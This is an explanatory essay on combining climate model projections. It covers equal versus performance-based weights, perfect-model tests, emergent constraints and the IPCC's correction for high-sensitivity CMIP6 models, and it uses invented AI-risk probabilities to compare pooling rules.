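Scientists who weight every model equally usually want the set of models to represent what might happen, as well as to give a good average. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) argue in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that using the models this way essentially assumes they are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They argue that none of these four assumptions is strictly true.

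The models are not independent because many share ideas or large pieces of code. They aren't equally plausible either. Some simulations have almost no September sea ice in the Arctic today, and others have more ice in 2100 than there is now, so a researcher who wants to know when the ice will disappear can hardly trust them as much as the rest.

The models may not be distributed around reality, because they share structural limitations that could make them all wrong in the same direction. Their range could be too wide if the ensemble includes clearly unrealistic models (the researchers' extreme example is a model of Venus) or too narrow if every model leaves out the same process. The researchers don't know which, and the answer may differ between temperature and rainfall, or between regions. Collins accepted all four criticisms and thought the problems might be impossible to overcome.

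The error identity holds without these assumptions, so the mean will still beat the average model even if all four are false. The assumptions matter for judging whether a different set of weights would do better, or how far the truth might be from the mean.

### Why unequal weights may be worse

Anyone who rejects equal weights has to propose others, and there is no agreed way to derive them. Scoring a model on how well it simulates today's rainfall is easy, but it is much harder to work out what the score implies about the model's projection for 2090 and then turn that into a weight. Weather forecasters can skip these steps because they find out every day whether their forecasts were right.

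In 2009, Knutti's group tested whether climate models that match observations better also agree more closely in their projections. They ranked 22 models on 37 observed features of the climate and compared the rainfall projections of the best 11 with those of the full set. The best 11 hardly agreed more than 11 models chosen at random, so selecting them would barely have narrowed the projections. They could still be more accurate, since models can agree and be wrong.

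Weigel gives reasons why a model that scores well on today's climate may not do well on a future one. A formula for clouds that works in the present climate may stop working in a warmer one. Feedbacks that are small now, such as those in the carbon cycle, may become important. Studies of the past century have found only a slight tendency for the models that do best in one period to stay ahead in another. Modellers have also used many of the observations to tune their models, so using the same observations to set weights risks counting the evidence twice.

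Wrong weights can also lose more accuracy than the best weights gain, especially when internal variability is high. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, using a simple artificial version of climate change in which they could control each model's skill. They combined two models using equal, best possible, random and worst possible weights, and calculated the expected squared error for each.

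A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that two models have independent errors that average zero, and that their expected squared errors are 1 and 2. If the better model has weight w, the expected squared error of the combination is:

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2

| Weight on the better model | Expected squared error | Compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (equal) | 0.75 | |
| 2/3 (best possible) | 0.67 | 11% lower |
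| 1/3 (best weights, but the wrong way round) | 1.00 | 33% higher |
| 0 (worst possible) | 2.00 | 167% higher |

Unequal weights do better than equal weights here only if the better model's weight is between 1/2 and 5/6. A researcher therefore has to know which model is better and avoid giving it too much weight.

Now suppose that chance fluctuations in each model's run add 2 to both squared errors, making them 3 and 4. Equal weights then give 1.75, and the previously best weights give 1.78, which is slightly worse. Because the fluctuations are independent, equal weights reduce them most, and that reduction now matters more than the difference in skill.

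But if one model's expected squared error is more than three times the other's, dropping it is better than averaging the two equally. This supports Knutti's view that climate scientists should find it easier to discard a few clearly defective models than to rank the rest.

Weigel describes a real example from seasonal forecasting, a study that combined the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' and the UK Met Office's systems for predicting summer temperatures. An equally weighted average beat both systems. Weights fitted to 40 years of past predictions did better still, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse than equal ones. Those researchers had a new result to learn from every summer, but nobody has yet verified a projection of the climate a century ahead.

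Knutti, who co-authored the 2010 warning, was also lead author of the 2017 paper that proposed unequal weights. He and his co-authors replied there that the danger is serious only when there are few models, or when a handful of models get most of the weight for reasons unrelated to the quantity of interest. This seems right for a favourable case such as Arctic sea ice. But the 2010 result is a good argument for equal weights where nobody has physical reasons to connect a model's present errors with its projection.

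Another argument for equal weighting is political. Some participants in international assessments consider it inappropriate to eliminate models. The 23 models that Knutti's group studied in 2009 came from 16 institutions in 11 countries, and a government that has paid for a model might not welcome an assessment that gives that model zero weight. In 2017, Knutti and his co-authors suggested asking which models are adequate for a particular purpose, so that one model could have more weight for sea ice and another for monsoons. Political convenience helps explain why equal weighting has lasted, but it isn't evidence that equal weighting is accurate.

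The IPCC acknowledged in 2021 that no universal and robust method for weighting models exists. The economist Charles Manski quotes this admission in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski 2026), but he thinks equal weights have no compelling foundation either and would prefer to stop combining the models altogether. He is right that equal weights are themselves a choice of weights. They are a sensible default when nobody can tell which models are better, but the default still needs a reason.

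### Three equal-weight answers from four probabilities

Suppose four models estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe, by the same date and under the same policies, as 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 90%. These numbers are invented, but published views differ by at least as much. Even with equal weights, there are several ways to pool these probabilities, and they give very different results.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by four, which gives about 26%. The median is the midpoint between the two middle values, or 6.5%. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes about 0.11. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the four odds together and takes the fourth root:

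(0.0040 × 0.0309 × 0.111 × 9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.106

Converting this back into a probability gives 0.106 / 1.106, or about 10%.

The result of equal weighting depends on the scale on which the models are averaged. Climate scientists have the same problem in a milder form. A model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the strength of the feedbacks that stabilise its climate, assuming that carbon dioxide has the same direct heating effect in every model. If the four warmings in the earlier example were climate sensitivities, averaging them directly would give 3.0 °C, while averaging the feedbacks and converting the result back would give 2.7 °C. The difference is small because the highest warming is 2.3 times the lowest. The choice of scale matters more in the AI example, where the highest odds are more than 2,000 times the lowest.

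The table shows how each rule responds when one estimate changes or someone adds a fifth.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 3%, 10%, 90% | 26% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Lowest changed to 0.0004% | 26% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Highest changed to 99.9% | 28% | 26% | 6.5% |
| A second 0.4% added | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| A second 90% added | 39% | 20% | 10% |

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if exactly one of the four models is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. A single high estimate then has a large effect on the mean. The 90% model alone contributes 22.5 percentage points. Changing the lowest estimate from one in 250 to one in 250,000 would make almost no difference.

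The geometric mean of odds suits a different situation, in which all four researchers are estimating the same underlying risk and each is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. Very confident answers in either direction then count as strong evidence, which makes the rule fragile. If one researcher answers exactly 0%, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others think, unless another answers 100%, in which case the pooled probability is undefined.

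The median uses the order of the estimates but ignores how far apart they are. It protects the result from people who exaggerate, but it also ignores how confident the most worried researcher is, even if they have noticed a danger the others missed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The median can also give inconsistent results when researchers report each route to catastrophe separately. Suppose three people estimate the chances of catastrophe through misuse and through an AI takeover, and at most one of the two can happen. The first person gives 1% for misuse and 20% for takeover, the second gives 2% for each, and the third gives 20% and 1%. The median for each route is 2%, which makes 4% in total. But the three people's own totals are 21%, 4% and 21%, with a median of 21%. The arithmetic mean gives about 15% either way. The geometric mean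 of odds has the same problem as the median.

The error identity might help us choose between the rules. It applies to probabilities if we count a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0, and it guarantees that the arithmetic mean will have a smaller squared error than the average model. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee, and in this example it would do worse than the average model if the catastrophe happened.

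But the arithmetic mean's guarantee is of little use for a single event. Three of the four estimates will be closer to the outcome than 26% if there is no catastrophe, and the 90% estimate will be closer if there is one. The true warming can fall in the middle of the climate models' projections, where their errors cancel, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome is always at one end of the scale and some model is always closer to it than the mean.

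The choice of rule should therefore depend on why the researchers disagree. When they hold incompatible theories of what advanced AI will be like (Yudkowsky and Soares's versus Narayanan and Kapoor's, for example), the arithmetic mean seems the most suitable of the three. Equal weights then mean that each theory is equally likely to be true, and the researchers are arguing about which one is true.

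### Who gets a vote

Equal weighting also requires deciding which models to include, and this affects climate ensembles too. In CMIP3, projections for 2100 seemed less certain under two lower-emissions scenarios than under a high one, although the opposite should be true. Knutti's group found in 2009 that this was only because fewer models had run the high scenario. Among the models that had run all three, the uncertainty under the lower scenarios was much smaller.

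Still, adding one climate model rarely changes the average much. If a fifth model agrees with the coolest or hottest of the four in the earlier example, the mean will be between 2.8 and 3.3 °C. In the AI example, a fifth model that agrees with the lowest or highest estimate moves the arithmetic mean to 21% or 39%, and the geometric mean of odds to 5% or 20%.

It is also much easier to join an AI ensemble. Anyone may contribute to CMIP if they have a working climate model and the computing time to run the agreed experiments. A new probability of AI catastrophe requires neither, and there is no obvious unit to count. The survey of AI researchers could count as one model or 1,321, and the six-premise and three-premise versions of Carlsmith's argument could count as one or two. If each of the 241 language models that Kauk questioned were counted separately at their median answer of 10%, adding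 them to the four estimates above would lower the arithmetic mean from 26% to about 10%, though few people would think the world had become safer.

Organisers could try to prevent this by giving one vote to each distinct argument and fixing the list before they see any numbers. They would then have to decide which arguments are distinct, and people who expect a catastrophe will probably disagree about that with people who don't. A fixed list also wouldn't help with people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who offer no probability to average.

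## Weighting climate models by their fit to observations

Equal weights make sense when nobody can tell which models are better. Climate scientists can sometimes tell, because they have decades of observations to compare their models with. How much the observations help depends on what they are predicting. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) describes a spectrum based on how much data is available for checking models. Weather forecasters are at one end, with plenty of data. Scientists who estimate how much carbon dioxide each region of land and ocean absorbs are at the other, with almost no direct measurements. Climate projections fall in the middle, because researchers can check a model only against the past.

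### Turning a misfit into a weight

The scheme that Knutti and several co-authors published in 2017 begins with a choice of diagnostics, which are features of the climate that scientists can both observe and simulate, such as the average temperature of each place or the recent warming trend. For each diagnostic, the researchers measure how far a model is from the observations, usually by squaring its error at every point on the map, averaging the squares and taking the root. Diagnostics come in different units, so they divide each distance by the median distance across all the models. They then combine the results into a single distance D for each model and convert it into a weight:

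weight ∝ exp(−D²/σ²)

Finally, they divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The constant σ controls how quickly a model loses weight as its fit gets worse. A model at a distance of σ gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one, and a model at 2σ gets less than 2%. (The full formula also reduces the weight of models that duplicate others.)

Suppose the four models that project warming of 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.6 °C lie 0.5σ, 1.0σ, 0.5σ and 1.5σ from the observations.

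| Projected warming | D/σ | exp(−D²/σ²) | Weight | Weight if σ is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 °C | 0.5 | 0.78 | 38% | 29% |
| 2.4 °C | 1.0 | 0.37 | 18% | 24% |
| 3.0 °C | 0.5 | 0.78 | 38% | 29% |
| 4.6 °C | 1.5 | 0.11 | 5% | 18% |
| Weighted mean | | | 2.59 °C | 2.85 °C |

Weighting by fit lowers the mean from 3.0 °C to 2.59 °C, mainly because the hottest model fits worst and loses most of its weight. Doubling σ halves every D/σ, which makes the weights more equal and raises the mean to 2.85 °C. A very large σ would make the weights equal again, while with a very small σ the two best-fitting models would share all the weight and the mean would be 2.5 °C.

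If the true warming is 2.8 °C, as before, the stronger weighting is wrong by 0.21 °C, the weaker one by 0.05 °C and equal weights by 0.20 °C. The stronger weighting does slightly worse than equal weights. The models projecting 2.0 and 3.0 °C fit the observations equally well, although the first is wrong by 0.8 °C and the second by only 0.2 °C. The hottest model also offset the two coolest in the equally weighted average, and the stronger weighting nearly removed it.

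So favouring the models that fit best doesn't guarantee a better projection, but the example doesn't show that weak weighting is better in general. If the true warming were 2.6 °C, the stronger weighting would be almost exactly right and the weaker one would be off by 0.25 °C. A single outcome isn't enough to choose σ, and climate scientists have no outcomes to compare their projections with.

The exponential formula is one possible choice. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) compares it with a simpler rule that makes each weight proportional to 1/D². Both rules rank the models in the same order and differ only in how much more weight they give to models that fit better. In our example, the simpler rule also happens to give 2.59 °C.

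### Choosing σ with a perfect-model test

Nobody can yet check a projection for 2100 against observations, so researchers test their weighting methods with perfect-model tests. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulation of the past as the observations. They weight the remaining models by how closely they match that simulation, use the weighted models to predict a range for the future, and check whether the removed model's projection falls inside it. They repeat this for each model in turn.

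A predicted range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the "truth" about 90% of the time. When σ is too small, a few models get nearly all the weight, so the range becomes too narrow and the "truth" falls outside it too often. Knutti and colleagues therefore chose σ = 0.37, the smallest value that still reached 90%.

They could have chosen the σ whose best estimates correlated most closely with the truth, but that would have given a smaller value. Correlation isn't affected by constant errors, so predictions that were all 1 °C too warm could still correlate perfectly with the truth. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted range is wide enough.

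The test is too easy if the removed model is closely related to one of the remaining ones. When the researchers kept only one model from each institution, the required σ rose to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider. They thought this might be too cautious, because the weighting then has to be loose enough to cover models with extreme behaviour. They acknowledged there is no objective way to settle the choice.

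A more basic limitation is that the test only shows how well models predict other models. If they all leave out the same process, they could predict each other very well and still be wrong about the Earth. Knutti and his co-authors call the test necessary and have more confidence in a weighting that passes it than in an untested one.

### Arctic sea ice

The 2017 study applied the method to the area of Arctic sea ice in September under a moderate emissions scenario. It used four diagnostics, all for 1980–2013:

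- the average extent of September sea ice
- the trend in that extent
- the average surface temperature in each place and month
- how much those temperatures vary from year to year

The researchers had physical reasons for these choices. Melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming and melting. Models with a strong feedback of this kind lose ice faster in both the past and the future, so the past trend helps predict the future one. The temperature diagnostics make it less likely that a model gets a high weight because it matched the ice by luck.

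The starting amount of ice matters too, and scientists can't simply correct it afterwards. Suppose the Arctic has 7 million square kilometres of September ice and a model starts with only 4 million. If scientists added the missing 3 million to all of the model's results, the corrected projection would stay at 3 million once the model's own ice had gone, however warm the Arctic became. Giving the model a low weight avoids this.

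The weighted models projected almost no September ice by 2100, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion. Weighting also raised the projected warming in the central Arctic by up to 2 °C. When the models were weighted by each diagnostic alone, the ice declined about as fast as in the unweighted ensemble or faster.

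In the perfect-model test, the predicted ice extents correlated strongly with the "true" ones for a range of values of σ, although near-duplicate models may have contributed to the correlation. The researchers warned against relying on the observed ice trend alone. Their weighted average suggested that natural variability may have caused part of the recent rapid decline, in which case a model that matched the whole decline could be too sensitive.

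This is good evidence that weighting can help when models have large errors in something that directly controls the projection. Collins doubted that rainfall would be as easy.

### Warming in the CMIP6 models

Global temperature is a harder test than sea ice because no model is as obviously unfit to project it as some are to project sea ice. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version of the method to 129 runs of 33 CMIP6 models. It compared the models with two reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a weather model.

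The researchers used five diagnostics for 1980–2014: the temperature trend, the geographical patterns of temperature and air pressure, and how much temperature and pressure vary from year to year. The trend correlates best with future warming but is also the noisiest. Two runs of one model can differ in their trends about as much as two different models do, so a model could get a high weight by chance. After testing several combinations, they gave the trend half the total importance and divided the rest equally among the other four.

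They chose σ the same way the 2017 study did, except that they required 80% of the removed models to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The required value ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the scenario and period, and they used the average, 0.43.

| Warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1995–2014 | Equal weights | Weighted | Likely range, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C | 3.1 to 4.6 °C |
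| Low emissions | 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.7 to 1.4 °C |

The likely range, which has a 66% chance of containing the outcome, became 13% narrower under very high emissions and 24% narrower under low emissions. Most of the change was at the upper end of the range. The best-fitting model received about 13% of the weight, four times what it would get under equal weighting, and the three worst-fitting models received about 0.1% each. Four of the five lowest-ranked models had a transient climate response above 2.5 °C, which is high for CMIP6, so giving them less weight lowered the average.

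Brunner and colleagues then tested the weights on 27 models from the previous generation, CMIP5. They treated each one in turn as the truth and excluded any CMIP6 models directly related to it. They scored the whole predicted distribution, so a prediction lost points for being centred in the wrong place and for being too wide. Weighting improved the median score by 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but in about 15% of cases it made the prediction worse, by up to about 25%.

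Under very high emissions, weighting did worst at predicting the warming of a Japanese model called MIROC-ESM. Its simulated past most resembled that of models with less future warming, so weighting lowered the prediction, but MIROC-ESM warmed more than the unweighted average. For other models, weighting helped under one emissions scenario and hurt under the other.

The biggest improvements often came when the model treated as the truth was far from the average. The researchers expect the real climate to be closer to the middle, partly because modellers tune their models to match it, so they warned against choosing a weighting method for its average improvement alone. Their results suggest that weighting usually helps, but the Earth is a single case and could be one of the exceptions.

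### Rewarding models for agreeing with each other

An earlier scheme, reliability ensemble averaging, used a model's agreement with the other models as well as its fit to observations. Giorgi and Mearns (2002), in *Calculation of average, uncertainty range, and reliability of regional climate changes*, proposed it for regional temperature and rainfall. In its simplest form, each model's weight is proportional to:

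(natural variability / model's bias) × (natural variability / distance from the average projection)

Neither fraction can exceed 1, so the method doesn't penalise models for differences small enough to be natural fluctuations. The average projection depends on the weights, so the calculation has to be repeated until both stop changing.

Suppose natural variability is 0.5 °C and two models both have a bias of 1 °C. One projects a change 0.5 °C from the average, and the other a change 2 °C from it. The first fraction is 0.5 for both models, but the second is 1 for the model near the average and 0.25 for the outlier. The outlier therefore gets a quarter of the other model's weight even though it fits the observations equally well.

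Reliability ensemble averaging gives more weight to models that agree with the others, which makes sense if the models are independent attempts to measure the same thing. But two models may agree because their developers copied the same code, and Cressie and colleagues call the neglect of such dependence a key limitation of the method. An outlier may also be the only model that includes an important process. Knutti's scheme instead gives less weight to models that resemble each other. *Upgrades to the reliability ensemble averaging method for producing probabilistic climate-change projections* (Xu, Gao and Giorgi, 2010) removed the agreement criterion and based the performance score on more variables.

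When researchers can't check any model directly, agreement among the models may be all they have to go on. Cressie and his co-authors faced this problem with nine teams' estimates of how much carbon dioxide different regions absorb or release. For each region and season, they gave more weight to teams whose estimates stayed close to the consensus. If their statistical assumptions hold, this weighting gives the most precise estimate of the consensus. But it doesn't test whether the consensus is right, and a team that was correct while the others shared an error would lose weight.

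### Emergent constraints

As an alternative to weighting models, researchers can look for a relationship between something observable and the future change they want to predict. If the relationship holds across the ensemble, they can measure the observable quantity in the real world and use the relationship to estimate the future change. They call this an emergent constraint because the relationship emerges from comparing many models.

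Suppose our four models simulated past warming trends of 0.15, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.28 °C per decade. These invented numbers lie exactly on a line:

future warming = 20 × past trend − 1

If the observed trend were 0.18 °C per decade, the line would give a future warming of 2.6 °C. If it were 0.13 °C, the line would give 1.6 °C, which is below all four projections. Unlike a weighted average, the line can give a value outside the range of the models, which is an advantage if the relationship is real and a danger if it isn't. In practice the models would scatter around the line, which would add uncertainty.

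Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, found a relationship like this in CMIP6, where the models' warming trends for 1970–2014 correlate well with their projected warming. They used the trend to weight the models, and the weights did well in a perfect-model test.

Relying on one observation can give a different answer from using several. Brunner and his co-authors used several and estimated a likely range of 1.6 to 2.2 °C for transient climate response. Two studies based on emergent constraints, which rely on one observation, found lower ranges of 1.3 to 2.1 °C and 1.2 to 2.0 °C. Adding diagnostics usually weakens the effect of weighting, because few models do equally well or badly on all of them, but it reduces the risk of trusting a model that matched one observation by chance.

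Searching for these relationships can also produce false ones. An ensemble contains a few dozen models, and each simulates thousands of quantities. If researchers tested 1,000 quantities unrelated to future warming, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. These chance relationships would probably weaken or disappear in the next generation of models. Knutti and colleagues add that a constraint may look stronger than it is if the models share structural problems. A physical explanation, such as the ice feedback in the Arctic, is therefore as important as the correlation.

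### Scoring the models or scoring the blend

Knutti's formula scores each model separately, an approach Grusdt and colleagues call individual performance weighting. In ensemble performance weighting, researchers instead look for the weights that make the combined prediction best match the observations. The two methods can give quite different results.

Suppose the observed temperature somewhere is 15 °C, one model simulates 16 °C and another 12 °C. With weights proportional to 1/D², the better model gets 90% and the combination comes to 15.6 °C. But weights of 75% and 25% would match the observation exactly:

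0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 12 = 15

The worse model gets more weight here because its error offsets the other model's. Adding copies of a model doesn't increase its total weight under this approach, because the copies add nothing new to the blend.

Grusdt and her co-authors prefer ensemble weighting when the aim is a good average. They calculate a distribution of plausible weights, which shows how uncertain the weights are. They also found that scoring all the diagnostics together works better than finding weights for each one separately and averaging them. In an artificial example, one model was much better at temperature and the other slightly better at air pressure. Scoring both diagnostics together gave the better model 79% of the weight. Averaging separate weights gave it only 60% and made the combined prediction less accurate.

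The drawback is that errors which cancel today may not cancel in a warmer climate. In the temperature example, the blend is right only because one model is too warm and the other is too cold. If the causes of those errors respond differently to carbon dioxide, the blend could drift away from the truth even though it matched the past perfectly. (Averaging also narrows the range of projections before any observations come in.)

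Some climate scientists call ensemble weighting "Bayesian model averaging", but statisticians use that name for something else. In the statisticians' method, each model is a hypothesis that might be correct. Its weight is the probability that it is the correct one, given the data, and the prediction combines the models' whole distributions:

P(outcome) = sum over models of P(model is correct) × P(outcome if that model is correct)

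If one model projects 2 °C and the other 4 °C, both with little uncertainty and equal weights, this method predicts a 50% chance of about 2 °C and a 50% chance of about 4 °C. Warming of 3 °C would be very unlikely under this method, whereas the blend predicts 3 °C.

The methods also respond differently as data accumulate. Suppose two models have average squared errors of 1.0 and 1.1, measured in units of the expected error variance. After 100 independent observations, the odds in favour of the better model are:

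exp(100 × (1.1 − 1.0) / 2) ≈ 150 to 1

The statisticians' method assumes that one of the models is right, so it will soon give nearly all the weight to one, even if both are wrong. A blend can keep both models as long as each improves the average.

According to Grusdt and her co-authors, the name "Bayesian model averaging" spread after a 2005 study by Raftery and colleagues on forecasting surface temperature. That study combined whole probability distributions and trained on the abundant data available in weather forecasting. Some later climate studies kept the name but instead fitted weights for an average of the models' predictions.

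Knutti and his co-authors chose σ to make the predicted ranges wide enough, and they didn't assume that any model was correct. The 38% weight on the model projecting 2.0 °C is therefore not a 38% probability that the model is right. Their formula still looks closer to the statisticians' version, since exp(−D²/σ²) has the same form as the probability of the observations if a model's errors follow a bell curve.

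### Does a good fit to the past mean a good projection?

All these methods except pure agreement depend on a connection between how well a model simulates the past and how well it projects the future. In Knutti's 2009 study of rainfall, that connection looked weak.

One problem is that modellers have already tuned their models to many of the observations used to weight them. Katzenberger and colleagues describe less obvious overlaps. Reanalyses are produced partly by a weather or climate model, so comparing a climate model with a reanalysis partly means comparing two models. And in many historical simulations, researchers supply the observed amounts of carbon dioxide instead of having the model calculate them from emissions. A good match with past temperatures in such a run is weak evidence that the model's carbon cycle is realistic.

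A model can also match observations because its errors offset each other. Katzenberger and her co-authors cite a study of CMIP6 models in which errors in cloud amount and cloud water content partly cancelled, making the simulated effect of clouds on energy look more accurate than it was.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for projections. Suppose clouds really cover 60% of a region, while a model has 48% cover but makes each cloud 25% more reflective. The total reflection is the same:

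0.60 × 1.00 = 0.48 × 1.25 = 0.60

Suppose warming reduces cloud cover by five percentage points in both the real world and the model. Real reflection falls by 0.05, but the model's falls by 0.0625. The model exaggerates the loss by a quarter, even though it would have scored perfectly on a diagnostic based on total reflection.

Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring the parts separately. For extreme heat, for example, Di Luca and colleagues added up the absolute errors in a place's long-term average temperature, its seasons, the difference between its days and nights, and the unusual heat on the day itself. A model therefore couldn't make up for cool summers with overly hot afternoons. Others examine the processes directly. A scientist studying rainfall might check whether a model has the right winds as well as the right amount of rain.

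The best test would be to weight models using data up to, say, 1990 and then compare their projections with what happened by 2020. Knutti and his co-authors explain why this is rarely possible. The older records are short and often poor, and 30 years may be too short for the effects of greenhouse gases to stand out from natural variability. Modellers have also seen the later data and used it to develop their models. Even a test without these problems would give only one result, which could be due to luck.

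The past may contain too little information about the climate's long-term response. Grusdt and her co-authors weighted 38 CMIP6 models so that their average climate sensitivity agreed better with an independent estimate. The weighting noticeably reduced the projected warming for 2100, but it reduced the average's total error for 1950–2014 by only about 0.4%, because climate sensitivity had little effect on warming over that period. Two sets of weights can therefore fit the historical record almost equally well and still give different projections for the end of the century.

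The observations are still useful. Knutti and his co-authors point out that a bad fit is a clear sign that something is wrong with a model, even though a good fit doesn't prove the model right.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Whether an error is serious depends on what a researcher wants to predict, so researchers can't say which model is best until they specify its purpose. Knutti and colleagues took the idea of asking which models are adequate for a particular purpose from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Wendy Parker.

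The two weighting studies show why the same model could deserve a low weight for sea ice and a high one for global warming. A model that is 2 °C too warm in the Arctic will probably lose its sea ice too soon, so Knutti and his co-authors counted errors in absolute temperature against it. But a model's overall temperature bias doesn't correlate with how much warming it projects, so Brunner's group removed the global average from each temperature map before comparing it with observations.

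Some faults, such as a serious failure to conserve energy or water, count against a model for almost any purpose. Other criteria don't involve observations. For a question about drought, for example, a researcher might prefer a model that treats soil and vegetation in detail to one that represents the ground as a bucket of water.

Choosing a purpose still leaves room for judgement, so Knutti and his co-authors want anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones, explain the physical reasons for choosing the diagnostics, and repeat the calculation with other datasets, periods and diagnostics. If the results change a lot, the weighting is probably too strong.

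## How the IPCC corrected for models that warm too fast

Several of the CMIP6 models that Brunner's group marked down were among the most sensitive to carbon dioxide. The IPCC had to decide how to handle such models in its 2021 report. In earlier generations, most models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) between 2 and 4.5 °C. In CMIP6, 10 of 55 models were above 5 °C, according to Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. Climate scientists came to call these hot models.

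High sensitivity alone doesn't make a model wrong. If doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 °C, the hot models would be the best ones. Enrico Scoccimarro, a climate researcher interviewed by Climate Foresight, points out that each component added to a model brings poorly known parameters, so a more complete model can be less accurate. That explains how the hot models could be wrong, but to find out whether they were, scientists needed an estimate of ECS that didn't depend on how many models gave each value.

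### Three lines of evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) estimated equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) from studies of the processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and evidence about climates in the distant past. An ECS below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from the last ice age, because a very sensitive planet would have cooled more than the Earth did.

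None of these lines of evidence is conclusive alone, so Sherwood and colleagues combined them using Bayes' rule. A small example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose ECS can only be 2, 3 or 5 °C, and all three seem equally likely at first. For each value, we estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if that value were true, then multiply those probabilities.

| ECS | Process studies | Recent warming | Past climates | Product | Probability |
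|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 14% |
| 3 °C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 83% |
| 5 °C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 3% |

Process studies alone would leave a 25% chance that ECS is 5 °C, and recent warming alone would leave 23%. Combining both with evidence from past climates reduces the chance to 3%. The multiplication behind this figure is valid only if the three lines of evidence are independent, given the true ECS. If two of them relied on the same faulty estimate, the result would be overconfident. The researchers also acknowledged that interpreting each line of evidence requires unprovable assumptions, so expert judgement may play a large role.

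Their likely range for ECS was 2.6 to 4.1 °C, and the IPCC's, a year later, was almost the same at 2.5 to 4.0 °C. The IPCC's very likely range ends at 5 °C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a higher value. Weighting the CMIP6 models equally would in effect put that chance at 18%.

Other studies tested the hot models directly and found that the most sensitive ones reproduced past temperatures poorly. Those that researchers tried on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too.

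### How the IPCC built its assessed warming

The IPCC called its corrected projections "assessed warming". It began by averaging the ranges from three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections using observed temperatures. One was the study by Liang and colleagues, which weighted models by their recent warming trends.

It then made a separate estimate with an emulator, a very simple climate model that runs in a moment and reproduces the global temperatures of complex models. The emulator's behaviour depends mainly on two numbers. The feedback parameter λ is how much extra heat the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, and the coefficient κ is how much heat the deep ocean takes up for each degree. If F is the heating caused by doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre, then approximately:

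ECS = F / λ

TCR = F / (λ + κ)

With λ = 1.3 and κ = 0.87, ECS is 3.0 °C and transient climate response (TCR) is 1.8 °C, which are the IPCC's best estimates. The IPCC chose the emulator's settings to match these best estimates and the ends of its very likely ranges, so the emulator brought evidence from process studies and past climates into the projections.

Finally, the IPCC averaged the two results. For example, if the adjusted models gave a range of 3.0 to 5.0 °C and the emulator gave 3.4 to 5.6 °C, the assessed range would be 3.2 to 5.3 °C. This is more cautious than multiplying probabilities, because an average of two ranges is never narrower than both of them. Caution was sensible because the two results weren't independent. Observed warming had shaped the three studies directly and had also helped determine the TCR range that the IPCC used to set the emulator. If recent temperatures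 were a misleading guide to the future, both results would be wrong in the same direction.

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives the IPCC's figures, before and after the correction, for warming by 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900. The 90% ranges are in brackets.

| Emissions | Unadjusted CMIP6 models | Assessed warming |
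|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 °C (1.3 to 2.8) | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.4) |
| Intermediate | 2.9 °C (2.1 to 4.0) | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) |
| High | 3.9 °C (2.8 to 5.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Very high | 4.8 °C (3.6 to 6.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) |

The correction lowered the central estimates by 0.2 to 0.4 °C and the upper ends of the ranges by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The lower ends stayed the same except under very high emissions. For the year 2100 itself, the gap between the corrected estimates and the raw average is larger, at 0.2 to 0.7 °C depending on the scenario, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The corrected estimates therefore have 15% to 29% less warming between 2015–2020 and the end of the century.

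### The problem for everyone else

Assessed warming solved the IPCC's problem but was of little use to scientists who study the effects of climate change. The IPCC supplied assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. A hydrologist studying floods in Bangladesh needs maps of daily rainfall, which only the full models provide. Many researchers therefore kept averaging all the CMIP6 models.

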